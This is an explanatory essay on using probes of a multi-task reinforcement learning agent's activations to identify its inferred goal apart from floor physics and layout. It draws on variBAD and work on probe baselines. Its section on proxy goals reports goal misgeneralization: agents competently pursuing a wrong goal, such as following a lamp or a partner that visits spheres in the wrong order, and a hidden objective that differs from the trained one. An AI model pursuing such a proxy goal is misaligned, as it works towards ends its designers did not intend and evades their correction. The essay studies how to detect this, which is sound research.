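# Probing an agent's internal state for the goal it has inferred, as distinct from physics and layout

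## Goals, physics and layout in an agent that handles many tasks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, a number it receives after each action. Some agents learn a single task, such as one video game. Others train on a large family of related tasks and face a different one in each episode (a run from start to finish). A many-task agent has to change its behaviour with the task, so something inside its neural network presumably changes too. Researchers would like to identify the current goal by inspecting the network's internal numbers partway through an episode. But tasks with different goals usually differ in physics or layout as well. The floor may be more slippery in one task than in another, or the objects may be in different places, so a reading that seems to reveal the goal may reveal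 only these other differences.

A toy example helps distinguish goals, physics and layout. A robot stands in a corridor nine tiles long, with a red box at one end and a blue box at the other. In some episodes the reward grows as the robot nears the red box, and in others as it nears the blue one. The floor is either dry, so every step succeeds, or wet, so three steps in ten fail and leave the robot where it was. The boxes can swap ends between episodes, and the robot can start on any tile.

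### How tasks differ

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) defines an MDP as a tuple M = (S, A, R, T, T₀, γ, H). S is the set of states (here, the robot's tile and the places of the boxes), and A is the set of actions (a step left or right). The reward function R determines the reward for each move from one state to the next. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and T₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and H is the number of steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

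Tasks could differ in any of these components, but *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) notes that tasks in one family commonly share their states and actions and differ only in reward function, dynamics and initial state. These correspond to goal identity (which of several reward functions applies), dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) and layout (where walls, objects and the agent are at the start). In the corridor, the goal is red or blue, the dynamics are dry or wet, and the layout is which box stands where.

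Researchers in the field mostly follow this division. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use "task" only for a particular MDP and refer to different goals only when the reward functions differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connect the division to safety. In their account, an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its grasp of the dynamics, and its goals to the reward function.

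The border between goal and layout, however, depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the boxes, "get near the red box" is one reward function whichever end the red box is at. If there are no boxes and one end of the corridor gives reward, "left end" and "right end" are two different reward functions, even though the robot's walk is the same as before. Many standard test environments are like this second case.

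### Given goals and inferred goals

The simplest way to get an agent to act on the right goal is to supply it as an input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a setup in which each episode begins with a sampled starting state and goal g. The goal stays fixed for the episode, the policy receives both state and goal at every step, and a goal-specific reward function r_g generates the rewards. Such an agent is goal-conditioned. For the corridor robot, the goal input could be a single number, 1 for red and 0 for blue. Finding that number inside the network would reveal little, since the network receives it at every step.

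Alternatively the designers withhold the goal, and the agent has to infer it. The robot then receives the state, its own last action and its last reward. The reward has to be among the inputs because, as Beck and colleagues point out, the unknown part of the task includes the reward function, and an agent cannot learn the best policy without information about it. An adaptive agent of this sort keeps its weights fixed and relies on memory. What it would ideally hold in memory is a task belief, a probability distribution over the possible tasks given everything observed so far. Zintgraf and colleagues define it as

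b_t(R,T) = p(R,T | history up to step t),

where the history consists of past states, actions and rewards. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, show how this belief builds up. For a task w,

p(w | history) ∝ p(w) × p(first state | w) × ∏ p(next state | state, action, w) × p(reward | state, action, next state, w),

with the product running over all the steps so far.

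The corridor's tiles run from x = −1 at the left end to x = +1 at the right, a quarter apart, with the red box on the right. The reward r at each step is minus the distance to the rewarded box, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each reward adds 8x(r + 1) to the logarithm of the odds of red against blue. On the middle tile, x is zero and both boxes are equally far away, so the reward is uninformative. If the robot starts there with even odds, steps right to x = 0.25 and receives −0.75, the probability of red rises to 0.62. Another step, to x = 0.5, and a reward of −0.5 raise it to 0.92. Both steps succeed, which also raises the probability of a dry floor from 0.5 to 0.67.

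In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a problem nearly the same as the version without boxes. A cart moves along a track for 30 steps towards a hidden goal at +1 or −1. Its reward is the negative distance to the goal, with Gaussian noise. The exact belief reduces to one number, the probability that the goal is at +1.

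The formula of Humplik and colleagues also shows when beliefs about goal and physics can be separated. In the corridor, the floor affects only the transition factors and the rewarded colour affects only the reward factors. If colour and floor vary independently across episodes, the exact belief is therefore a product of a belief about the goal and a belief about the floor. If instead every wet episode in training had rewarded blue and every dry one red, two successful steps would raise the probability of red to 0.67 before any reward arrived. An ideal reasoner would then use evidence about the floor to infer the goal. A trained network may mix the two beliefs in either case.

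A task belief helps an agent maximise return because the best action depends on that belief. Humplik and colleagues show that the current state and the current belief together suffice for an optimal decision, so the agent can discard the rest of the history. The belief also governs exploration. A robot on the middle tile has to move to learn anything, and it may have to retrace its steps if it guesses wrong. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, the optimal policy explores only insofar as the information helps to raise the return.

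This argument is limited because many tasks do not require the full belief, as Humplik and colleagues also remark. A wet floor slows the robot in both directions and hardly affects which way it should go, so the robot could earn nearly all the available reward without estimating slipperiness. Training to maximise return therefore pushes an agent to track whatever changes the best action, which will usually include the goal and may or may not include the physics. The belief can also take different forms. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes agents that hold it implicitly in a recurrent network (one that carries numbers forward from step to step) from agents that learn an explicit posterior distribution.

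### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property from a network's internal activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what a network's intermediate layers contribute. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original model f turns an input x into activations f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps those activations to a property z.

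For the corridor, a researcher would first train the robot and freeze its weights, then run it for, say, 10,000 episodes. They would record the activation vector h at the tenth step of each episode and label it "red" or "blue" according to the reward function in force. A linear probe estimates the probability of red as σ(v·h + c), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher would fit v and c on 8,000 episodes and score the probe on the other 2,000, usually by the share of correct predictions. If both goals are equally common, guessing yields 50 percent. Belinkov gives 87.8 as an example score and asks whether it is high or low. Answering that requires a comparison, such as the score of the same probe trained on the raw input.

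A high score shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the agent uses it. Belinkov observes that the probe and the original model are trained separately, and that the probe's success is a correlation between activations and labels that may play no part in the model's output. Belinkov's review includes work in which a probe could learn to predict a property that was of no use in the original model's task. Kuo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options with unknown payout rates. A learned mapping recovered something close to the exact belief from the memory of an untrained recurrent network. They explain that an untrained memory can still keep an uncompressed record of the history, and a sufficiently powerful mapping can do the inference itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of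 interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn that decodable information may have no role in a model's decisions. To get evidence that the agent uses the information, researchers must change the activations and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

A low score from a linear probe also does not prove that the network lacks the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present without being linearly decodable.

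### Proxy goals and goal misgeneralization

Suppose a lit lamp sat on the rewarded box in every training episode. A robot that heads for the lamp then gets at least as much reward as one that infers the rewarded colour, and its task is simpler. Reaching the lamp is a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that induces similar optimal behaviour to the true goal in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones. An episode with the lamp on the wrong box is a divergent episode, because the two goals require different paths. If the robot still walks competently to the lamp, this is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known case, from Langosco and colleagues,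 is a video-game agent that runs past the coin it should collect.

All this may happen even when the reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an adaptive agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. In training, it had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included past reward. Standing still or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Good training scores also do little to rule out a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if situations where the proxy and the true goal diverge make up a small enough share of training, some policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment also comes within a given tolerance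 of the best training return. If the lamp is misplaced in one episode out of a hundred, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, following the lamp lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

People who worry about proxies would like to read goals from inside a network because the proxy and the intended goal produce the same behaviour on ordinary episodes, and designers may not think in time of the episodes where the behaviour would differ. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective that training selects for from the one that a trained system may itself optimise, and argues that only the system's internal workings determine the second. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plans moves in a box-pushing puzzle, expresses the hope that directly identifying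 a model's goal would let people monitor for goal misgeneralization and correct it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is a goal to find inside an agent, because different internal mechanisms can realise the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a separate classifier given only the raw weights could not predict which task a network had learned. This result applies to comparisons between separately trained networks. A single many-task agent has the same weights in every episode, so whatever makes the robot behave differently in red and blue episodes must be in its inputs or activations. The objection is stronger against attempts to read an agent's goal in general. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese while registering only that it seeks something yellow. Its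 internal state would not settle whether cheese was the goal.

### Five meanings of "the goal"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word, which covers at least five things.

| Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|
| Goal identity: which task applies | Red pays in this episode |
| Target location: where the thing to be reached lies | The rewarded box is at the left end |
| Success criterion: what counts as success | The rule "the robot is at the red box" |
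| Success state: whether the goal is now satisfied | The robot is at the red box at this moment |
| Pursued goal: what the policy in fact pursues | The robot goes wherever the lamp is |

Goal identity and target location are the easiest to confuse. If each colour is rewarded equally often and the boxes swap ends at random, the rewarded box is on the left in half of the red episodes and half of the blue ones. If the activations encoded only whether the rewarded box is on the left, a probe for colour would be 50 percent accurate. If they also encoded the arrangement of the boxes, a flexible probe could compute the colour even if the network never did. In the boxless corridor and on the track of Kuo and colleagues, identity and location coincide, so no probe can separate them.

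The success criterion is a rule that covers situations the robot may never enter. Colas and colleagues include it in their definition of a goal, which pairs a compact code for the goal with a function that measures progress towards it. A network could carry the code without the function. Detecting a success state is different from finding either one, because a probe for "success now" might work merely because the robot is standing beside a box.

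The pursued goal is the sense of "goal" that matters most for misgeneralization, and it is the hardest to probe for. A probe needs a label that varies between the recorded episodes. The rewarded color varies between red and blue, but if the robot follows the lamp in every episode, the probe has no contrasting examples from which to learn that habit. The robot's memory might even correctly encode that red is rewarded while the robot walks to the lamp on the blue box.

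## How to test for the goal separately from physics and layout

Of these five meanings, goal identity is the easiest to test for, because experimenters choose which reward function applies in each episode and so have a reliable label. The difficulty lies in showing that a probe which predicts this label is picking up the goal, and not the floor or the starting position. An experiment that could show this has five steps:

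1. Freeze the agent's weights and run it in test episodes that combine every goal equally often with every physics setting and every layout (a crossed design).
2. Record the activations at each time step, and calculate how accurately an ideal reasoner could name the goal from the agent's observations so far (the evidence ceiling).
3. Train the probe under some physics settings and layouts and test it under others.
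4. Train the same kind of probe on the agent's raw input, on an untrained copy of the network and on random labels, and compare the scores.
5. Remove or replace the information that the probe found, and see what changes.

### The evidence ceiling

A simpler example is a corridor with nine tiles and no boxes, where the robot starts in the middle. The goal is one of the two ends, and the robot gets a reward of 1 each time it enters that end and no reward for anything else. The floor is either dry or slippery, and half of all steps fail on a slippery floor. The goal and the floor type vary independently, with even odds for each.

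Until the robot reaches an end, it receives zero reward under either goal, so a probe can predict the goal with at most 50 percent accuracy. If a probe reliably does better, the data must leak the goal. The first visit to either end reveals the goal, because if one end gives no reward, the other does. The robot gets evidence about the floor sooner. One slip proves the floor is slippery, while three steps without a slip lower the probability of a slippery floor from 50 percent to (1/8) / (1/8 + 1), or about 11 percent.

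The ceiling on probe accuracy at step t is the average, over episodes, of the largest probability in the exact belief b_t. For guessing whether the floor is dry or slippery, the ceiling is 75 percent after one attempted step and 94 percent after three. For guessing the goal, it depends on how the robot moves. If the robot always heads for the left end, it arrives at step four in every dry episode but in only one slippery episode in sixteen. The ceiling at that step is 100 percent on dry floors, 53 percent on slippery ones and 77 percent overall. By step eight, the overall ceiling is 91 percent, so a probe that scores 77 percent matches the ceiling at step four but falls 14 points short at step eight. Researchers should report accuracy separately for dry and slippery floors, because the ceilings differ even when goals and floors are perfectly balanced.

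Larger environments need approximations. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) computed exact beliefs with Bayes' rule in T-shaped mazes, and approximated them with sampled states where the state was continuous. Another option is to train a separate model to predict the goal from the full history. Belinkov lists such models among the upper bounds, or "skylines", for a probe.

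Researchers can also use the exact belief to predict what an agent's memory should contain. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) report experiments suggesting that these agents' activity works as a belief state. Lambrechts and colleagues found that as recurrent agents trained, their memory came to share more information with beliefs about variables that mattered for control, and less with beliefs about irrelevant ones.

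### Crossing goals, floors and layouts

Suppose the reward is on the left in 90 percent of slippery episodes and on the right in 90 percent of dry ones. A probe that detects only the floor type, and predicts "left" for slippery and "right" for dry, scores 90 percent on the goal. The same probe scores 50 percent on crossed data, where the reward is on the left in half the episodes for each floor type.

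For the corridor, a full crossing might use two goals, two floors and three starting tiles, with 800 episodes for each of the twelve combinations. Researchers can run these episodes even if these factors were correlated in training, since the agent's weights no longer change. However, crossing only separates the goal from factors that the researchers thought to vary. If a proxy accompanies the goal in every test episode, they still can't distinguish the two.

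Common test environments often vary one factor at a time. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021), a comparison of agents on problems where part of the state is hidden, describes several. In Semi-Circle, the hidden goal position affects only the reward. In Wind, the goal is the same in every task, and a hidden wind term alters the movement. Neither environment alone can show whether a goal reading still holds when the physics changes.

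Behaviour alone is also ambiguous between goal and physics. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's goal, policy and model of the environment are related. Planning derives the policy from the goal and the model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned agent, the policy and the goals together determine an approximate model. If goal and physics change together, an observer cannot attribute the resulting change in policy to either one.

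### Training on one floor and testing on the other

A good score on crossed data rules out a probe that reads only the floor, but it does not show that the network represents "left" in the same way on both floors. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) gives a parallel from brain research. A linear decoder trained to tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog should work on new measurements of responses to the same two pictures, even if the signals come from the retina. Testing whether the signals carry the category requires pictures of other cats and dogs.

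Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this idea into a measure called cross-condition generalization performance. It is how well a linear decoder trained on some combinations of conditions performs on combinations left out of training. They recorded neurons in monkeys that switched between two sets of rules for the same four images. The rules changed without warning after 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys had to infer which set applied, much as an adaptive agent infers its goal. Decoders for several variables, including the hidden rule set, generalized to the left-out combinations in the hippocampus, two prefrontal areas and simulated networks.

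Decoding the goal in new episodes is too weak a test if the probe was trained on every combination of goal and physics. Suppose the average activations for left-dry, left-slippery, right-dry and right-slippery lie at four random points in a space of many dimensions. A linear probe trained on all four combinations can separate left from right in new episodes, but it can also separate left-dry and right-slippery from the other two, a grouping the robot has no use for. If the probe trains only on dry episodes, its accuracy on slippery ones will average 50 percent across such random arrangements.

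Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an approximate formula for this loss. In the corridor's terms, a probe trained on dry episodes makes errors on slippery ones at the rate

error ≈ Φ(−α × d / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance between the average "left" and "right" activations on the slippery floor is d, and σ is the spread of the slippery activations along the probe's direction. The alignment α is the cosine of the angle between the left–right direction on the dry floor and the one on the slippery floor. If d is four times σ, perfect alignment gives an error of 2 percent, an angle of 60 degrees gives 16 percent, and a right angle gives 50 percent.

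If the goal directions on the two floors are at a right angle, a probe trained on the slippery floor would still find the goal there. Failed transfer is therefore evidence against a shared code for the goal, not against the goal's presence. The formula also assumes a decision threshold midway between the two averages on the slippery floor. If the floor merely shifts all activations, a probe that keeps its old threshold can fail even though the directions match. Partial transfer is likely in practice, since Yang and colleagues observe that alignment in real settings rarely becomes perfect.

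### An agent that has learned the correlation

Crossed test data raise a further problem if the agent trained on the correlated episodes. As soon as it slips, it should be 90 percent confident that the reward is on the left, because in training the reward was usually on the left when the floor was slippery. In crossed episodes that belief is right only half the time. Before the agent reaches an end, a probe that reads its belief perfectly will therefore score 50 percent against the true goal, the same as a probe that reads the floor. The table gives the beliefs that an ideal reasoner would hold after training on the correlated episodes.

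| What has happened so far | Reward on the left | Floor slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| One slip | 90% | 100% |
| One slip, then a visit to the left end with no reward | 0% | 100% |
| Three steps left without a slip | 19% | 11% |
| A fourth such step, which reaches the left end and pays | 100% | 36% |

An unrewarded visit to the left end shows whether a probe is reading the agent's goal belief or the slipperiness of the floor. After the visit, the agent's belief that the goal is on the left falls from 90 percent to zero, but the floor is as slippery as before. Researchers could fit a probe to internal states from before the agent visits either end, in episodes where floor and goal are correlated. They could then apply it to slippery episodes after the agent has found no reward at the left end. If the probe reads the floor, it will still output "left" and be wrong every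 time. If it reads the goal belief, it will switch to "right".

The experimenters should take the reading after the robot has returned to the middle, because during the visit its input contains both its position and the missing reward. They should also move the robot according to a fixed script. A robot that acts freely will head for the right end once it has ruled out the left, and its position will then reveal the goal.

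Visits to the right end provide a further check. A missing reward there should raise the belief in "left", whereas a signal that records only the missing reward would look the same at both ends. The goal depends on both the end visited and the outcome, since "left" follows from a reward at the left end or no reward at the right. If memory stored only these two facts, along independent directions, a linear probe for the goal could get at most three of the four cases right. If the network has inferred the goal, a linear probe may be able to get all four.

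A powerful decoder can compute a belief from a stored record of the input, as it did with the untrained memory that Kuo and colleagues studied. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) call crediting the network with that belief the "readout fallacy". They propose that a network that represents a belief in the strict sense should also have discarded input information irrelevant to that belief. They tested recurrent networks that tracked a hidden quantity through 40 noisy measurements, and compared them with a "copycat" that stored only the most recent 13. The trained networks estimated the quantity accurately, but probes recovered the exact belief less well from them than from the copycat, and recovery worsened during training.

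This is in tension with the rising correlations that Lambrechts and colleagues found. Training may explain part of the difference, since Kalburge and Lengyel rewarded their networks for a single best estimate rather than a full probability distribution. Either way, good performance does not guarantee that a probe can read the agent's belief. Where researchers can calculate the exact belief, they should train a probe to predict both that belief and the true goal.

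### Input, untrained networks and random labels

The input baseline can use the agent's current input alone or the whole history. Once the robot is back in the middle of the corridor, its current input is the same under both goals, so a probe on that input scores 50 percent, and a better score from the activations must come from memory. A sufficiently powerful probe on the full history would score 100 percent, so a more useful test there compares a simple probe on the history with a simple probe on the activations. This shows whether the network has made the goal easier to read than it was in the raw history. The baseline matters in a different way for agents in the game Craftax and in simulated ant mazes, where the goal may already be in the input or the weights.

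In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared linear probes on an agent's memory with baseline probes on the raw board. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with different levels. The memory probes vastly outperformed the raw-board probes. When the researchers gave the probes a three-by-three patch instead of a single square, the raw-board probes improved significantly and the memory probes hardly at all. This suggests that the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

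An untrained copy of the network gives a baseline for what the architecture does by itself. Random connections can mix "which end" with "paid or unpaid" so that even a linear probe finds the goal, so a trained agent that passes the four-case test should also beat its untrained copy. The difference can be small. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. The probes reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the model's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, compared with 96.3 percent on a version with untrained context layers.

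Hewitt and Liang's main proposal is a control task that tests the probe's own capacity to learn. Each word type receives a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The activations cannot encode these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. With 45 possible labels, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made memorisation much easier. Selectivity was also higher for the trained second layer (31.4 points) than for the untrained version (20.6), although their real-task accuracies were nearly equal.

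In a control task for an agent, layouts would take the place of word types. Researchers could give each of several hundred mazes a random label and measure how well the probe learns the labels. The analogy is loose, and Belinkov remarks that it is unclear how to apply control tasks beyond properties of single words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is one that purely memorises, which makes the task unlike the real one. If the test mazes are all new, memorised labels do not help, so the control task adds little.

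A more recent variant suits the corridor better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

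In the correlated corridor, one would shuffle the goal labels among the slippery episodes and, separately, among the dry ones. The shuffled labels keep their 90 percent association with the floor but lose any other connection to the goal. A probe that reads only the floor scores 90 percent on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. A probe that reads the goal after the agent has visited an end scores 100 percent on the real labels and its control scores 90 percent, so its selectivity is 10 points.

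### Separate readings from shared storage

A probe for the goal and a probe for the floor can both succeed even if no part of the network is devoted to either. Suppose the goal g is +1 for left and −1 for right, the floor f is +1 for slippery and −1 for dry, and two neurons have activations g + f and g − f. Each neuron mixes both factors, but adding the two activations and halving the result gives g, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives f. Bernardi and colleagues rarely saw neurons that responded to a single variable, although linear decoders could separate several variables.

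A probe can separate the goal from the floor even if their directions are not at right angles. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, a probe that reads at a right angle to the floor's direction excludes the floor and still picks up 87 percent of the goal signal. At 10 degrees it picks up only 17 percent, which may be lost in noise. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) concerns this kind of partial overlap in the brain. The researchers trained a decoder to tell high-value from low-value options shown on the left, then tested it on options shown on the right. As the title indicates, they see a trade-off in which overlap helps a reading carry over from one side to the other, while separation helps keep track of which value belongs to which option.

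Networks may still tend to represent goal and floor separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences that five hidden processes generated together. A joint representation of all five would have varied in 242 dimensions, and separate representations in only 10 in total. The activations settled at about 10. When the processes depended on each other in a way that separate beliefs could not capture, the networks still began with separate representations and only gradually added dimensions. The last row of the table above shows the error that separation can cause. After the fourth clean step, a robot that treated goal and floor as independent would lower its estimate of the probability that the floor is slippery to 6 percent, whereas the reward on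 the left should raise it to 36 percent.

Designers can also build the separation into the agent. *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-RL* (2021) presents an agent built to hold one belief about the task and another about the state. In an ordinary agent, researchers can remove one factor from the activations to test whether a probe for another factor depends on it. To remove a direction w from the activations h, they compute h − (h·w / |w|²) w, which leaves no component along w. If they remove the floor direction and a retrained goal probe still works, the probe does not depend on that direction.

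When factors overlap, it is hard to remove one completely without damaging another. In the 60-degree example, removing the goal probe's direction leaves half the goal signal along the floor's direction, and removing that half would also remove the floor signal. Barez and colleagues warn that erasure may leave residual information or damage other concepts, either of which can mislead.

Researchers can test whether the agent acts on the goal information by changing that information in the running network. They can delete the goal direction and see whether the robot still finds the correct end, or copy the goal component from a "left" episode into a "right" one and see whether the robot turns around. Barez and colleagues explain that deletion tests whether behaviour depends on the information, and copying tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Unchanged behaviour after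 a deletion is weak evidence that the agent ignores the goal information, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. A convincing result would also show the robot changing its destination while coping with the slippery floor as well as before.

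## VariBAD: an agent trained to predict rewards and transitions

Designers who want to know what an agent has inferred can train it to keep its belief in a known place. Zintgraf and colleagues did this with variBAD, an adaptive agent that condenses its experience into a few numbers. During training, those numbers must help predict the agent's rewards and the effects of its actions. Nobody labels the tasks, so if the numbers encode the goal, that is because doing so helped with prediction.

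### The encoder, the decoders and the policy

VariBAD represents the unknown task by a latent variable m, a short list of numbers (five in the published experiments). A recurrent network, the encoder, processes the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number. These define a distribution q(m | history up to step t), which serves as an approximate task belief. Unlike the exact belief b_t, q is a distribution over codes for reward and transition functions rather than over the functions themselves.

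Two more networks, the decoders, make predictions from a code m. The reward decoder estimates p(next reward | state, action, next state, m), and the transition decoder estimates p(next state | state, action, m). Both use the same weights for every task, so m must contain the information that differs between tasks. The policy receives the current state and the means and standard deviations of the belief. After training, the agent needs only the encoder and the policy.

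At each step t, the encoder and decoders learn to maximise

ELBO_t = E[log p(states and rewards at all steps | m)] − KL(q(m | history up to t) ‖ q(m | history up to t−1)).

ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to the observed states and rewards. The first term, the reconstruction term, measures how well the decoders predict the whole sequence, including the steps after t, when m is drawn from the belief at step t. A belief that only recorded past rewards would score badly on this term, because it also has to support predictions about places the agent hasn't visited yet.

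The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, and it is subtracted from the score. If one of the five numbers goes from its starting mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this term lowers the score by 2.3 units of log-probability. The change therefore raises the overall score only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

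The complete objective is L = E[J + λ Σ ELBO_t], where J is the policy's return and λ sets the weight of prediction relative to return. In their experiments, however, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the encoder on prediction alone. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) defend this choice in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if the policy's learning signal reached the encoder, the code would become entangled with the current policy and favour short-term performance over the general structure of the task.

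The choice also affects what a researcher can expect to find in the belief. Training on return does little to make the corridor robot track how slippery the floor is. A transition decoder's loss scores every prediction of a slip, so training favors an encoder that stores the floor type, even if the policy never uses it.

### Two decoders and one shared code

Given m and the actions, the log-probability of a sequence splits into separate sums:

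log p(states, rewards | m, actions) = log p(first state | m) + Σ log p(next state | state, action, m) + Σ log p(reward | state, action, next state, m).

The first sum concerns the dynamics and the second concerns the goal, as in the formula for the exact belief, so variBAD may appear to keep goal and physics separate.

But both decoders read the same m, and nothing in the objective makes them use separate numbers within it. If m stored the goal g and floor f as g + f and g − f, both decoders could still work well, since each can recover the factor it needs.

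The encoder's output format slightly favors representing the floor and the goal with separate numbers. The encoder outputs a standard deviation for each number but no correlations. Suppose the robot has already slipped but has no evidence yet about the goal. With the mixed code, both numbers are uncertain but their difference is known exactly, which the encoder cannot express. Separate numbers would avoid this problem. Measuring how strongly this affects a trained network requires tasks in which both the floor and the goal vary.

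### The hidden goal in the gridworld

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested variBAD on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goal is a cell it cannot observe. The agent receives +1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps it returns to the corner while the goal stays put, and training covers four such episodes in a row. The reward decoder has 25 outputs, each giving the probability of reward at one cell.

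The exact belief is easy to calculate. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of N cells, each has a prior probability of 1/N. A visit without reward rules a cell out and leaves the others equally likely. After the agent has searched k of the N cells without reward, the probability is therefore

p(goal at a given unsearched cell) = 1/(N − k),

and it is zero for the searched cells. Zintgraf and colleagues do not state N. They say that the goal can be anywhere "except around the starting cell". If this excludes the corner and its three neighbours, N is 21. Each candidate then starts at 4.8 percent, rises to 9.1 percent after ten empty cells, and reaches 50 percent when only two are left.

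Once the agent's route has covered k of the N candidate cells, it has found the goal in a share k/N of episodes. In the rest, its best guess is right with probability 1/(N − k). An ideal reasoner therefore names the goal correctly with probability (k + 1)/N on average, which is the evidence ceiling. With 21 candidates and ten searched, the ceiling is 52 percent, so a probe with that score is as accurate as the evidence allows at this stage.

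VariBAD's predictions behave in the same general way. In the example Zintgraf and colleagues plot, the predicted probability of reward falls to zero on visited cells, and the agent searches the others until it finds the goal. The variance of the latent numbers then drops close to zero and their means settle. They picked this example by hand as representative, and they do not report how far the predicted probabilities are from the exact ones.

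The latent variance is a worse guide to uncertainty than the decoder. In the exact belief, uncertainty falls each time the agent searches a new cell, but VariBAD's latent variance rises slightly before the agent finds the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues take this rise as a sign that their starting distribution may not be the best one. A researcher who watched only the variance might conclude that the agent was becoming less sure of the goal during a successful search.

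The agent's behaviour is further evidence that its belief is roughly correct. Four of 20 training runs produced the best possible search strategy, and the others came very close. From the third episode on, variBAD performed about as well as an agent that knows the goal from the start.

### A belief that training made readable

The gridworld gives better evidence than an ordinary probe result that the agent uses what the researchers can read. The policy network has no memory of its own, so when the agent restarts in the corner and heads for a goal it found earlier, information about the goal can reach the policy only through the ten numbers of the belief. This follows from the architecture, so no intervention is needed to show it.

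The policy and the reward decoder are still separate networks, and they may use the same belief differently. The decoder's map shows where the model predicts reward, which need not be where the policy will go. One could test this by replacing the belief mid-episode with one from an episode with a different goal, then checking whether the agent changes course to match the new map. Zintgraf and colleagues do not report such a test.

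The main limitation is that the designers trained the agent to make its belief readable. They trained the encoder to produce numbers from which a decoder could predict rewards, and then used that decoder to read the numbers. The method's success is therefore little evidence that it would work on agents trained on reward alone, whose memory may hold the goal in a form that is much harder to read.

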